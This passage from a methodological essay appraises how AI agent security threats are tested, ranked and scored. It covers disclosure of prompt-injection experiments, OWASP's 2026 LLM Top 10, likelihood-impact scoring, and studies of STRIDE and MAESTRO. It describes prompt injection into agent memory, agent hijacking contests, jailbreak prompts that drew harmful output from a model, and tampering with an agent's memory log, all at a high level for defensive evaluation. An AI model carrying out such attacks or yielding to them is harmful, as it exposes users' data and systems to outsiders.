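Finally, results may no longer hold after the model changes. Companies update models without announcing it, and Rando and colleagues point out that this leaves researchers unsure which version they are testing. Updates can also make a model more vulnerable, as happened with the later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The consultant should save the experiment as a script and rerun it after each update to the model, the agent or the filter.

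### What to release and what to withhold

Someone who wants to repeat the experiment needs:

- the exact model version, the date and the way the consultant accessed it, plus any compression
- the agent's code, instructions and settings
- the starting notes, with any private information replaced
- the rule or program that decides whether an attack succeeded
- the result of every run, including baseline runs and failures
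- the code for the statistics

Evertz and colleagues ask for most of the technical details on this list. Building on tools that other people already have also helps. CAISI, for example, used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, and published the corrections and additions it made.

The consultant may have good reason to withhold the names of affected customers and the exact text of an attack that still works on a product in use. The company that makes the product should get the full text immediately, and an independent tester could receive it privately and confirm the result. CAISI, for example, is receiving data from the hijacking contest that includes participants' attack strategies. The consultant can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the file after the company fixes the flaw.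 Readers can then check that the consultant didn't change the attacks after publishing the hash.

Disclosing the number of attempts, the definition of success and the failures gives an attacker little help, so safety doesn't justify hiding them. Keeping the filter's rules secret is harder to judge, because it may slow down real attackers for a while but also prevents outsiders from running a proper adaptive test. Readers would then have to trust the consultant's own figure of 45 percent.

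## Ranking and scoring threats

A developer who accepts that all twelve of the consultant's threats are real still has to decide which to work on first. That depends on how often each attack will happen elsewhere and how much harm it will do, which the consultant can't determine by testing their own agents. Good figures for either are rare, so authors ask experts, count recorded incidents, or rate each threat on a scale and do arithmetic with the ratings.

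### Asking experts

In a simple vote, each expert ranks the threats and the organiser adds up the ranks. Voting is quick, and it draws on experience that never reaches a database, such as failures consultants have seen at clients who insist on confidentiality. But when experts vote on which threats "matter most", some may rank them by how often they occur and others by the worst possible outcome, and the total then measures neither. The votes also aren't independent. Three hundred practitioners who have read the same few posts about prompt injection provide much less evidence than three hundred who have each investigated attacks themselves.

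In structured elicitation, experts give numerical estimates that events could prove wrong. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known method, Delphi, in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts give their estimates anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

The consultant might ask five experts, "Of 1,000 deployed agents that have long-term memory and read strangers' web pages, how many will, in the next 12 months, store a note planted by an outsider?" Suppose they answer 2, 5, 8, 10 and 200. The mean is 45, which is far from every answer, and the median is 8. Before using either number, the consultant should ask why one expert said 200. That expert may have counted promotional notes planted by companies, a practice Microsoft has found companies attempting, while the others thought only of criminals. The consultant can then specify whether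 promotional notes count and ask all five experts again.

Each expert should also give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. The organiser can check whether an expert's ranges are too narrow by including some questions whose answers are already known. If only 12 of an expert's 20 ranges contain the true answer, the expert is overconfident, and a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke gives overconfident experts less influence on the result. Experts who do well on these questions may still forecast new attacks poorly, but a plain vote doesn't check anyone's judgement at all.

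### OWASP's 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on votes. For the edition released on 3 August 2026, the project also used records of incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, it gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who started the list, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the decision.

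The vote counted for 75 percent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 percent. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads chose this split because they consider the list a consensus product and think one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. The incidents could still move an entry by "a tier" where they differed sharply from the vote.

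Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, lists the changes:

| Entry | What it concerns | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input that redirects the model | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks of private data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | A model with too much power to act | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | Flawed or malicious outside components | 3 | 4 |
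| Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted training | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Runaway costs and overloaded services | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of a model's instructions and other hidden text | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the stored data a model searches | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software trusting a model's output | 5 | 10 |

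These moves don't show how much the incidents affected the ranking, because the votes and some definitions also changed. Help Net Security attributes the four-place rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners' growing worry about cost. Hidden Context Exposure replaced a narrower entry on leaked system prompts. To isolate the effect of the incidents, a reader would have to compare the final list with one based only on the 2026 vote.

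The vote and the incident records differed most on two entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident records, and finished seventh.

### What a quarter of the weight can do

Weights don't determine a ranking until someone chooses a formula for combining the two sources. Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights, but none of them gives the formula. The most obvious choice, a weighted average of ranks, would not have kept prompt injection first:

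1. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents.
2. Its weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.
3. An entry that was second on both would average 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0.
4. A lower average is better, so that entry would take first place.

Sensitive Information Disclosure may have ranked second in both the vote and the incidents, since Invicti calls it the only entry on which the two fully agree. Even if it didn't, any entry ranked second in the vote and seventh or higher in the incidents would have overtaken prompt injection, because its score would be at most 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25. Prompt injection would stay ahead of an entry ranked second in both only if the vote had more than 90 percent of the weight.

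Other formulas could produce OWASP's order. The project might have combined shares instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more than a narrow one. Suppose the vote had 75 percent of the weight and incidents had 25 percent. If prompt injection received 30 percent of the voting points and 2 percent of the incidents, while disclosure received 15 and 20 percent, prompt injection would score 23 and disclosure 16.25. With only 20 percent of the voting points, prompt injection would score 15.5 and rank below disclosure.

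Alternatively, the project might have limited how far incidents could move an entry, or its leaders might have seen the calculated order and decided to keep prompt injection first. According to Invicti, prompt injection stayed first mainly because of the leaders' explanation for its low incident count. If that is accurate, judgement had more than 75 percent of the weight for this entry. An author who combines two rankings should publish the formula, the vote totals and the incident counts so that anyone can recalculate the order.

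### The "defense effect"

The project leads attribute the shortage of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes their reasoning that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

This could well be true, but a low count can have several causes. The number of recorded incidents is:

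attempts × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that become public

If attackers try one kind of attack 100,000 times, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and 1 percent of successes become public, the result is 10 public records. Another kind of attack, tried 1,000 times with a 20 percent success rate and 5 percent of successes becoming public, also produces 10. OWASP's explanation concerns the success rate, but fewer attempts or more secrecy would also lower the count.

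If defences explain the low count, we should expect three things:

- Companies' private logs contain many failed attempts at prompt injection.
- Companies with weak defences suffer more successful attacks per attempt than companies with strong ones.
- When a company adds a defence to half of its agents, chosen at random, attacks on that half succeed less often.

Logs of failed attempts would be the easiest evidence to collect, but they wouldn't be enough to show that defences work, since attacks may also fail because they are clumsy. Comparing success rates between companies would be more informative. If 40 of every 100,000 attempts succeed at well-defended companies and 2,000 succeed at poorly defended ones, defences are keeping many incidents out of the databases, whereas figures of 40 and 45 would mean they are keeping out few. Another test is to compare types of attack. Invicti describes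 instructions hidden in images, audio or video as mostly undefended, so under OWASP's explanation they should succeed more often per attempt than instructions in ordinary text.

Successful defences seem unlikely to explain why there are so few recorded incidents. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, and every model in CAISI's hijacking contest failed at least once.

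The two could both be true if companies let the model be fooled but limit the damage. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." In that case, private logs should contain many successful injections that did little harm, whereas if companies are blocking the attacks, the logs should contain few successful injections. Researchers would need to count blocked and contained attacks separately to find out which is happening.

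In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Wilson describing the new edition as testing the community's expertise against real-world incidents. For prompt injection, no result could have lowered the ranking. Many incidents would have confirmed that the threat was serious, and the project leads took a small number as a sign that defences were working. This resembles Herley's ratchet, and the data described above would be a way to avoid it. The leads would also have to apply the same correction to other entries, because companies defend their supply chains too, and correcting only for prompt injection gives it an advantage.

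Even proof that defences are keeping incidents of a threat low wouldn't automatically justify ranking it first. It would be a good reason to keep those defences, since incidents would probably rise without them. But a team with a month to spare needs to know how much harm another month of work would prevent, which may be little for a threat it already handles well. An author should say whether a ranking takes existing defences into account, because this can change the order considerably.

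### Other reasons for the gap

The databases may also undercount prompt injection for reasons unrelated to defence. A vulnerability database records flaws, so a flaw that attackers exploit a thousand times may appear as one record, and a flaw in a company's private agent may not appear at all. Misinformation is easier to notice because a customer who gets a false answer from a chatbot can post a screenshot, whereas an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page tries to hide it. If this bias matters, confidential investigations at a random sample of companies should find a much higher proportion of prompt injections than the public records show.

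The categories may also have lowered the count for prompt injection, because they mix causes, such as prompt injection, with results, such as the disclosure of sensitive information. When an injected instruction makes an agent leak customer data, the public record may describe only the leak, and a classifier will reasonably file the incident under disclosure. This explanation seems at least as likely as the defense effect, and it is easier to check. Researchers could find the original investigations, where they exist, of incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency, and count how many of those incidents began with prompt injection.

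The 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to sort make this more of a concern. If each of the 6,639 sorted records went into one category and prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower, it had at most 603 records (6,639 ÷ 11), because at least ten other categories had as many or more. There are more unsorted records than that, and many of them could be injections if brief records tend to leave out the cause of an incident.

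The classifiers will also have made mistakes. Suppose they labelled 4 percent of records as prompt injection, and a check by hand shows that they recognise only half of the real cases and wrongly apply the label to 1 percent of everything else. The true share t then satisfies:

0.04 = 0.5t + 0.01(1 − t)

This gives t = 6.1 percent, about 1.5 times the rate the classifiers reported. To measure these error rates, two people could label a few hundred records without seeing the classifiers' answers. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 18 injections at this rate, so they should add extra records from the categories where hidden injections are most likely.

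Finally, the vote and the databases may have measured different things. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. OWASP's misinformation entry covers mistakes that no attacker caused. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a security flaw, reports it as critical, and takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Someone who thinks of security as protection against attackers could reasonably rank such mistakes low even if they happen every day.

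Splitting the incidents into those with an attacker and those without would show whether this explains the gap. If misinformation still ranks near the top among the attacks, practitioners did underestimate it. Otherwise, the vote and the incident data may accurately measure different things, and averaging them would hide the difference.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

The consultant had no vote or incident database to draw on, and multiplied likelihood by impact, as is common in practitioner frameworks. Suppose the theft of medical notes gets 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 10, and planted promotional notes get 4 and 3, for a score of 12. The promotional notes rank higher, but raising the likelihood of theft from 2 to 3 would bring its score to 15 and reverse the order.

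*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same arithmetic and 1-to-5 scales. It grades scores of 20 or more as critical, 12 to 19 as high, 6 to 11 as medium, and 5 or less as low. The consultant's 10 is therefore medium and the 12 is high, so a small difference between two guesses changes the category.

*STRIDE-AI* gives two different thresholds for a critical score. Its text counts a score of 20 as critical, but a caption counts only scores above 20. The only possible score above 20 is 25, so under the caption's rule a threat would need the maximum rating on both scales. In the paper's case study, prompt injection against a test chatbot scored 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical under the text's rule but not under the caption's.

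In the case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added defences, and the success rate of their attacks fell from 80 to 15 percent. They lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which reduced the score to 10, or medium. But their likelihood scale measures how much skill and equipment an attacker needs, and attackers could get the same tools as before. Another analyst following the written scale could have left the likelihood at 4 and the threat at critical. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on an analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

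A deeper problem is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning they show which of two values is higher but not by how much. Finishing positions in a race are similar, since the runner in fourth place didn't necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second. Multiplying the ratings treats a likelihood of 4 as twice a likelihood of 2, which nothing in the consultant's definitions supports.

To see why this matters, suppose the five steps stand for these amounts:

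| Rating | Chance per year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | £1,000 |
| 2 | 1% | £10,000 |
| 3 | 5% | £100,000 |
| 4 | 20% | £1 million |
| 5 | 60% | £10 million |

The theft of medical notes then has an expected loss of 1 percent of £10 million, or £100,000 a year, and for promotional notes the figure is 20 percent of £100,000, or £20,000. The theft has the lower score but five times the expected loss. If the losses instead rose evenly from £100,000 to £500,000, the expected loss would be £5,000 for the theft and £60,000 for promotional notes. Both tables are consistent with the consultant's ratings, but they rank the two threats in opposite orders.

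If one threat is at least as likely as another and at least as harmful, it should rank at least as high, however far apart the levels on each scale are. But on a five-by-five grid, 100 of the 300 pairs of different positions have one threat that is more likely and another that is more harmful. Ranking these pairs requires numbers that aren't on the scale. The consultant could print both ratings and leave such pairs unranked, or replace the ratings with estimated probabilities and losses.

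### Checking how fragile the order is

An author who keeps the scores can at least run a sensitivity check by changing the inputs a little and seeing whether the result changes. For the two threats above, the consultant could vary each rating by up to one step within the 1-to-5 scale, which gives 54 combinations. Promotional notes score higher in 35 of them, theft scores higher in 14, and the two tie in 5.

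These counts aren't probabilities, because some combinations are more plausible than others. But they show that the consultant shouldn't present the order as settled. Running the same check on all twelve threats would give each a range of possible ranks. If a threat stays in the top three throughout, its position doesn't depend on a single doubtful guess. A threat that moves between second and ninth needs better evidence before anyone uses its rank to set a budget.

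The check should also cover choices that look like technical details, such as the boundary between medium and high or the weight on a vote. OWASP could publish its list at incident weights of 0, 25 and 50 percent so that readers can see which entries depend on the weighting.

### Whether people give the same scores

Measuring how much ratings vary requires several raters. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used scheme in ordinary software security, grades the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its users answer fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system, so it leaves less to judgement than the consultant's scales do.

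People using CVSS still disagree about scores. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68 percent rated the same flaws differently than they had the first time. This is the share of participants who changed their ratings, and it doesn't measure how much the ratings changed or how many were wrong. Most users knew about the problems and still found CVSS useful. But if experienced users can't reliably reproduce their own answers to fixed questions, two consultants probably won't agree on a "4 out of 5" given without any such questions.

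OWASP is extending CVSS to AI with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. ai-era's *OWASP* dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and Invicti reports that the new Top 10 includes a mapping to AIVSS. In the 2025 draft, version 0.5, an analyst rated ten features of an agent, such as its autonomy and its use of tools and memory, and added them up to get an agentic risk score out of 10. The formula was:

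AIVSS = (CVSS score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × threat factor

The threat factor reflected how far attackers had got in exploiting the flaw. With a factor of 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in an agent with an agentic score of 3 would get the average of the two scores, 6. Averaging therefore lowers the flaw from critical to medium on the CVSS scale, but a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server is just as dangerous when the agent on it is simple. Drafts can change their formulas, so AIVSS scores from different versions may not be comparable.

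The long use of CVSS doesn't validate AIVSS, because AIVSS also requires analysts to rate an agent's features, and they can disagree on those ratings. To validate it, researchers would have to show that analysts working separately reach similar scores, and then that flaws with higher scores go on to cause more harm.

Naik and colleagues are unusually open about how far the numbers from AgentStripes, their scheme for grading AI agents, can be trusted. The scheme awards a particular release of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. Language-model judges rate 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets, from 0 to 3. The scheme records the strength of the evidence separately, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points but must also pass fixed requirements, and it can't earn more than two stripes unless runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.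 Excellent documentation therefore can't make up for missing tests, as it could if the scheme simply averaged the scores.

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only the agents' code and documentation. They could assign a level to 18, of which 17 got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 came out as "undetermined" because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. The consultant could also allow "undetermined" as a score, which would be more honest than guessing 3 out of 5.

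When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. Repeating judgements on identical evidence therefore made the levels look much more stable than they were. The judges also came from one family of models, so their agreement is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy.

The study also included a useful sensitivity check, which showed that the results depended on the thresholds between levels and not on the scoring weights. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they state that the settings are not yet calibrated and the levels not yet validated. Until someone carries out the validation study they have proposed, nobody will know whether an agent with four stripes is safer than one with two.

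### Whether scores predict harm

Consistent scores can still be useless to a buyer if they have low predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts the outcome it is meant to indicate. To test predictive validity, the author has to set the scores in advance and compare them with what happens.

Suppose the consultant publishes scores for twelve threats, with no ties, and follows a group of companies for a year. Four of the threats occur and eight don't, which makes 4 × 8 = 32 pairs of one threat that occurred and one that didn't. If the threat that occurred had the higher score in 24 pairs, the scores were right for 75 percent of the pairs, compared with an expected 50 percent for guessing. A random order would do at least as well about 11 percent of the time. Twelve threats in one year are too few for a firm answer, so the consultant would need more years of data or results pooled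 with other authors.

The outcome used to test a score also has to match what the score is meant to predict. The consultant should test a likelihood rating against whether the threat occurred, and the product of likelihood and impact against total losses. They should also check whether the product forecasts losses better than the likelihood rating alone, since multiplying by a poor estimate of impact could make the forecast worse.

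Probabilities are easier to test than ratings. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Attackers should exploit about 1 in 10 of the flaws with an estimate of 10 percent, and if they exploit only 1 in 100, the estimates are wrong. Nobody can check a rating of "4 out of 5" this way until the consultant says what it means.

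If companies read the consultant's list and protect themselves against the top three threats, those threats may cause few incidents, and accurate scores will look wrong. This is the defence effect again, but here the consultant can prepare for it by recording each company's defences at the start. The consultant can then test how well the scores predict harm by looking at companies that have done nothing about a threat. Comparing these with similar companies that acted on the list gives an estimate of how much harm the warning prevented.

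## Testing whether the framework helps people find threats

The consultant also claimed that teams using the list find threats they would otherwise miss. This claim is about people, so attacking a test agent or counting incidents can't show whether it is true. Even an accurate list won't help a team that can't work out how the threats apply to its own agent.

To test such a claim, a researcher gives several analysts or teams the same system and asks them to list its threats. The researcher then compares each list with a reference list, which is the best available account of the threats the system really faces, and calculates three measures:

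- Precision is the share of the listed threats that are valid.
- Recall is the share of the valid threats that the analyst listed.
- Productivity is the number of valid threats the analyst finds per hour.

Suppose an analyst lists 20 threats in four hours, and 14 of them are valid. The reference list has 25 threats. Precision is 14 ÷ 20 = 70 percent, recall is 14 ÷ 25 = 56 percent, and productivity is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 valid threats an hour.

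Increasing recall can reduce precision. If a system has 25 valid threats, an analyst who lists only one obvious threat has perfect precision but 4 percent recall. Another who lists 60 threats, 20 of them valid, has 80 percent recall but only 33 percent precision. Compared with a list of 14 valid threats and six false ones, the 60-threat list adds six valid threats and 34 false ones. If a developer can dismiss a false threat in five minutes, dismissing the extra false ones takes less than three hours, which is worthwhile if one of the six extra valid threats would have exposed medical records.

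### STRIDE's first measurement

STRIDE originated at Microsoft in 1999, and *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) credits it with starting systematic threat modeling. By 2013 Microsoft routinely used it on all its products, and several guides to secure software development endorsed it. But *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) reported that no empirical study had yet quantified its cost and effectiveness. STRIDE's critics had no better evidence. One claimed that his company's alternative found threats just as well in less time, citing 30 industrial projects but no data.

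Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. The students analysed, in teams, a system for publishing digital newspapers with about 50 pages of documentation. Each team drew a diagram of how data moves through the system and used a STRIDE table to see which types of threat applied to each part. For example, a user is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six types. The team then worked through checklists of more specific threats.

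In the first two years, the system had no security controls. In the third, the students added controls on who could log in and what each user could do, and then looked for the remaining threats.

| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of the threats the teams wrote down were valid, but the teams missed about two-thirds of the threats that applied. The productivity figure for the first two years counts only the time spent finding threats, and it falls to 0.9 threats an hour if the time spent writing them up is included. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more.

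In the first two years, the typical student rated each step easy or normal in difficulty, and students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the threat-finding step harder tended to find more valid threats. This is a reason to distrust a framework if the only evidence for it is that its users liked it.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 36 percent is good. Students with no method might have found 20 percent or 50. STRIDE may have helped the third-year teams, who wrote security requirements both before and after using it. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system could tell who its users were. Afterwards, teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious logins. But by then they had also spent much longer thinking about the system, which could have produced the same improvement.

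### Comparing two versions of STRIDE

STRIDE has two common variants. In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst examines each part of the system diagram. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines each exchange between parts, such as a device sending a command to a home's control box. Tuma and Scandariato compared the variants in a 2018 experiment in which 110 students analysed a home monitoring system. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams and randomly assigned each team to a variant.

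| | Precision, 2018 | Precision, 2022 | Valid threats per hour, 2018 | Valid threats per hour, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per element | 62% | 40% | 4.35 | 2.5 |
| Per interaction | 58% | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The per-element variant did slightly better on both measures in 2018 and slightly worse on both in 2022, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Most of the 2022 gap in productivity comes from one per-interaction team that found ten valid threats in under an hour. Without that team, the per-interaction average drops to 2.8.

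Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, which for precision meant within 5 percentage points of each other. When the test didn't show equivalence, they concluded that the variants are not equivalent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that two methods are equal isn't evidence that they differ. Precision varied so much from team to team, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, that showing equivalence within 5 points would have taken roughly 500 teams per variant, and the replication had 12 for one and 10 for the other.

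According to Mbaka and Tuma, the 2018 experiment found one significant difference, which was in recall. Their replication didn't measure recall, so it couldn't confirm that result. A difference found in one experiment doesn't always appear in another. They describe a pair of experiments comparing two other risk assessment methods, one visual and one textual. The first found the visual method better for identifying threats, and the second found the two equivalent.

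The fall in precision between 2018 and 2022 may have little to do with STRIDE. The 2022 teams mostly had two members and about two hours, while the earlier teams had three to five members and about four hours. The replication also counted a threat as false if the team left out its description or the assumption behind it. One team listed 70 threats and got credit for only seven. Precision figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers scored the threats the same way.

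### Assumptions that remove threats

Whether a threat is valid also depends on what the analyst assumes about the system. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) examined 96 threat models of an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of them in a two-and-a-half-hour session, and experts wrote the other five. The 96 models contained 640 assumptions in total.

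Students used 58 percent of their assumptions to rule out threats and experts used 74 percent, although five experts are too few for a firm comparison. The assumption "Encryption keys are stored safely", for example, removes several threats at once. Students didn't explain how about 70 percent of their assumptions affected the list of threats, and fewer than one in ten of their assumptions referred to an attacker's abilities or motives.

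The study doesn't measure how many threats people find, but its description of how they use assumptions shows why a trial has to control those assumptions. If an analyst of the consultant's agent assumes that only the user can write to its memory, the analyst will leave out every attack through a web page. This will look careless or sensible depending on whether the researcher accepts the assumption. Scandariato and colleagues gave all their teams the same basic assumptions. When one team also assumed that storage space was unlimited, the researchers took this into account in counting the threats it had missed. In a real project, a false assumption of this kind may go uncorrected until an attacker exploits it.

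### MAESTRO and an automated STRIDE

If Huang is right that older methods deal poorly with AI agents, MAESTRO should reveal threats that STRIDE misses. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond the Mandate*. They studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf, and used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to it. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of setting up the protocol. The instructions described the protocol but left out MAESTRO's vocabulary and the catalogued threats.

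The five runs produced 124 threat descriptions. A second language model judged whether these covered each threat in the catalogue, and the researchers checked the matches. In the final count, STRIDE-GPT fully matched 19 threats, partially matched 13 and missed 16, so it covered 67 percent of the catalogue if partial matches count and 40 percent if they don't. It missed four of the seven threats about accountability, such as a marketplace concealing which seller was responsible, but only one of the nine about forged or misused authority. All 124 descriptions matched something in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added no new threats.

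This is a reasonable check on the catalogue, as Aviv and colleagues intended, but not a fair comparison of MAESTRO and STRIDE. Researchers compiled the catalogue, while a language model wrote each STRIDE analysis in a single run. The 16 misses could be due to the researchers' extra work, and experts using plain STRIDE might have found all 16 threats. The catalogue also served as the reference list, so MAESTRO had 100 percent recall by definition.

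The model judge may also have overlooked matches. The researchers checked all 32 matches by hand and changed one from full to partial, but they didn't check the misses in the same way. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 missed threats, but only to decide whether each was real and separate, not whether STRIDE-GPT had found it. If the judge overlooked a match in four of the 16 cases, the true coverage is 75 percent. Overlooked matches make the rival method look worse, so researchers should check a model judge's rejections as carefully as its matches.

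A controlled comparison would give some analysts plain STRIDE and others an AI-specific method, and have both groups analyse the same system for the same amount of time. Aviv and colleagues did not test their catalogue with analysts. They considered comparing it with two AI adaptations of STRIDE, but found no public material that would let them reproduce either one. Authors who want their frameworks tested should publish the instructions, templates and at least one complete analysis.

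### Why one application isn't validation

In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) built a threat model from a review of 45 sources. The threat model links 24 threats to the parts of a language-model system that need protection, such as training data and the model's parameters. Karagjaur validated it in two ways.

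The first test mapped the threat model onto Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download. Six of the seven system parts had a full counterpart, giving a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1. This score shows that the parts named in the thesis exist in one real system, but a threat model could score 1.0 and still omit half of the threats.

For the second check, Karagjaur ran 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. The model gave harmful output for 78 percent of the applicable prompts without an official safeguard and 70 percent with it. This confirms one of the 24 threats and suggests that the safeguard is weak. With so few prompts, the safeguard may have had no effect. If we treat the two results as independent samples of 100, the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from a 4-point increase in harmful output to a 20-point reduction. Neither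 check measured whether a security team finds more threats with the thesis than without it.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent they had built. They then attacked the agent in two ways, replaying network traffic to overload it and altering the log file it used as memory. Both attacks measurably slowed the agent, and the researchers concluded that MAESTRO was "viable" for mapping threats in operation.

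The attacks show that this agent was vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that MAESTRO helps people find threats. Overloading a system is denial of service and altering its log is tampering, and both are among STRIDE's six threat types. Zambare and colleagues consider STRIDE inadequate for such agents, but an analyst using it could well have found both attacks.

An author who chooses the test system will tend to choose one that suits the framework. The consultant, for instance, wrote the twelve threats after working with agents that have long-term memory, so most of the twelve may well apply to another such agent. The consultant also already knows the threats and would probably find them without the list.

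A worked example still shows that someone can complete the steps, exposes unclear instructions, and gives readers an analysis to copy. It becomes a modest test if someone with no connection to the author chooses the system, a second team analyses it without the framework, and the author states beforehand how many more valid threats the team using the framework must find to count as a success.

### Who writes the reference list

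Scandariato and colleagues took their reference list from STRIDE's own checklists. Two of them decided which entries applied to the newspaper system. They counted a team's threat as valid only if it matched one of these entries, fitted the assumptions and described a realistic attack. For the first two years, both scored every report separately, and they disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats.

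Such close agreement suggests that they applied the rules consistently, but the rules would have counted a real threat as a mistake if it was missing from STRIDE's checklists. The 36 percent recall therefore measures how thoroughly the students applied STRIDE and doesn't show what STRIDE leaves out.

The problem would be worse for the consultant. If the reference list consists of the consultant's twelve threats, anyone who copies them out will get perfect recall. A fairer list would draw on people who haven't seen the framework, records of past incidents, and any flaws the researcher has planted in the system.

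Even a good reference list will be incomplete, so analysts may find valid threats that aren't on it. Reviewers should examine every unmatched threat without knowing which method produced it. Suppose they decide that two of the six threats counted as false in the first example were real. The reference list grows from 25 to 27, and the analyst's count of valid threats rises from 14 to 16. Precision rises from 70 to 80 percent, recall from 56 to 59 percent, and productivity from 3.5 to 4 valid threats an hour.

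Comparing two experts' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats are still missing. Suppose one expert lists 20 valid threats, another lists 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second expert found 15 of the first expert's 20, or 75 percent. If that expert found the same share of all the threats, the total is 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24. The two lists together contain 23 threats, so about one is missing. The true total is probably higher, because experts tend to notice the same obvious threats and overlook the same obscure ones.

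### Students as stand-ins for professionals

Researchers use students because they can recruit dozens at once and train them all the same way. Mbaka and Tuma analysed 15 replication studies in software engineering and found that 73 percent had only academic participants.

Students can have more training in threat modeling than professionals. Those in the newspaper study had three lectures of two and a half hours each, which covered STRIDE in depth, whereas most practitioners had two hours of training or less, according to a Microsoft account that Scandariato and colleagues cite. But professionals usually know their own system much better than students know one they have just read about.

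Students and professionals also have different incentives. Mbaka and Tuma graded students only on taking part, because students who expect marks for their results tend to pad their lists with doubtful threats. A professional has less reason to do this, since someone on the team will have to deal with every threat listed.

Experts and non-experts may also need different kinds of help. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, a plan for further experiments, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) note that experts tend to cover the STRIDE categories fairly evenly, while non-experts report many tampering, denial of service and information disclosure threats. A list that reminds people of neglected threats could therefore help non-experts a great deal but experts hardly at all.

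For these reasons, the students' 36 percent recall is a poor estimate of how a bank's security team would do. Comparing two groups of students who used different methods is more informative, because inexperience affects both groups. If one method clearly helps students more, it is worth trying with professionals.

### A trial of the consultant's list

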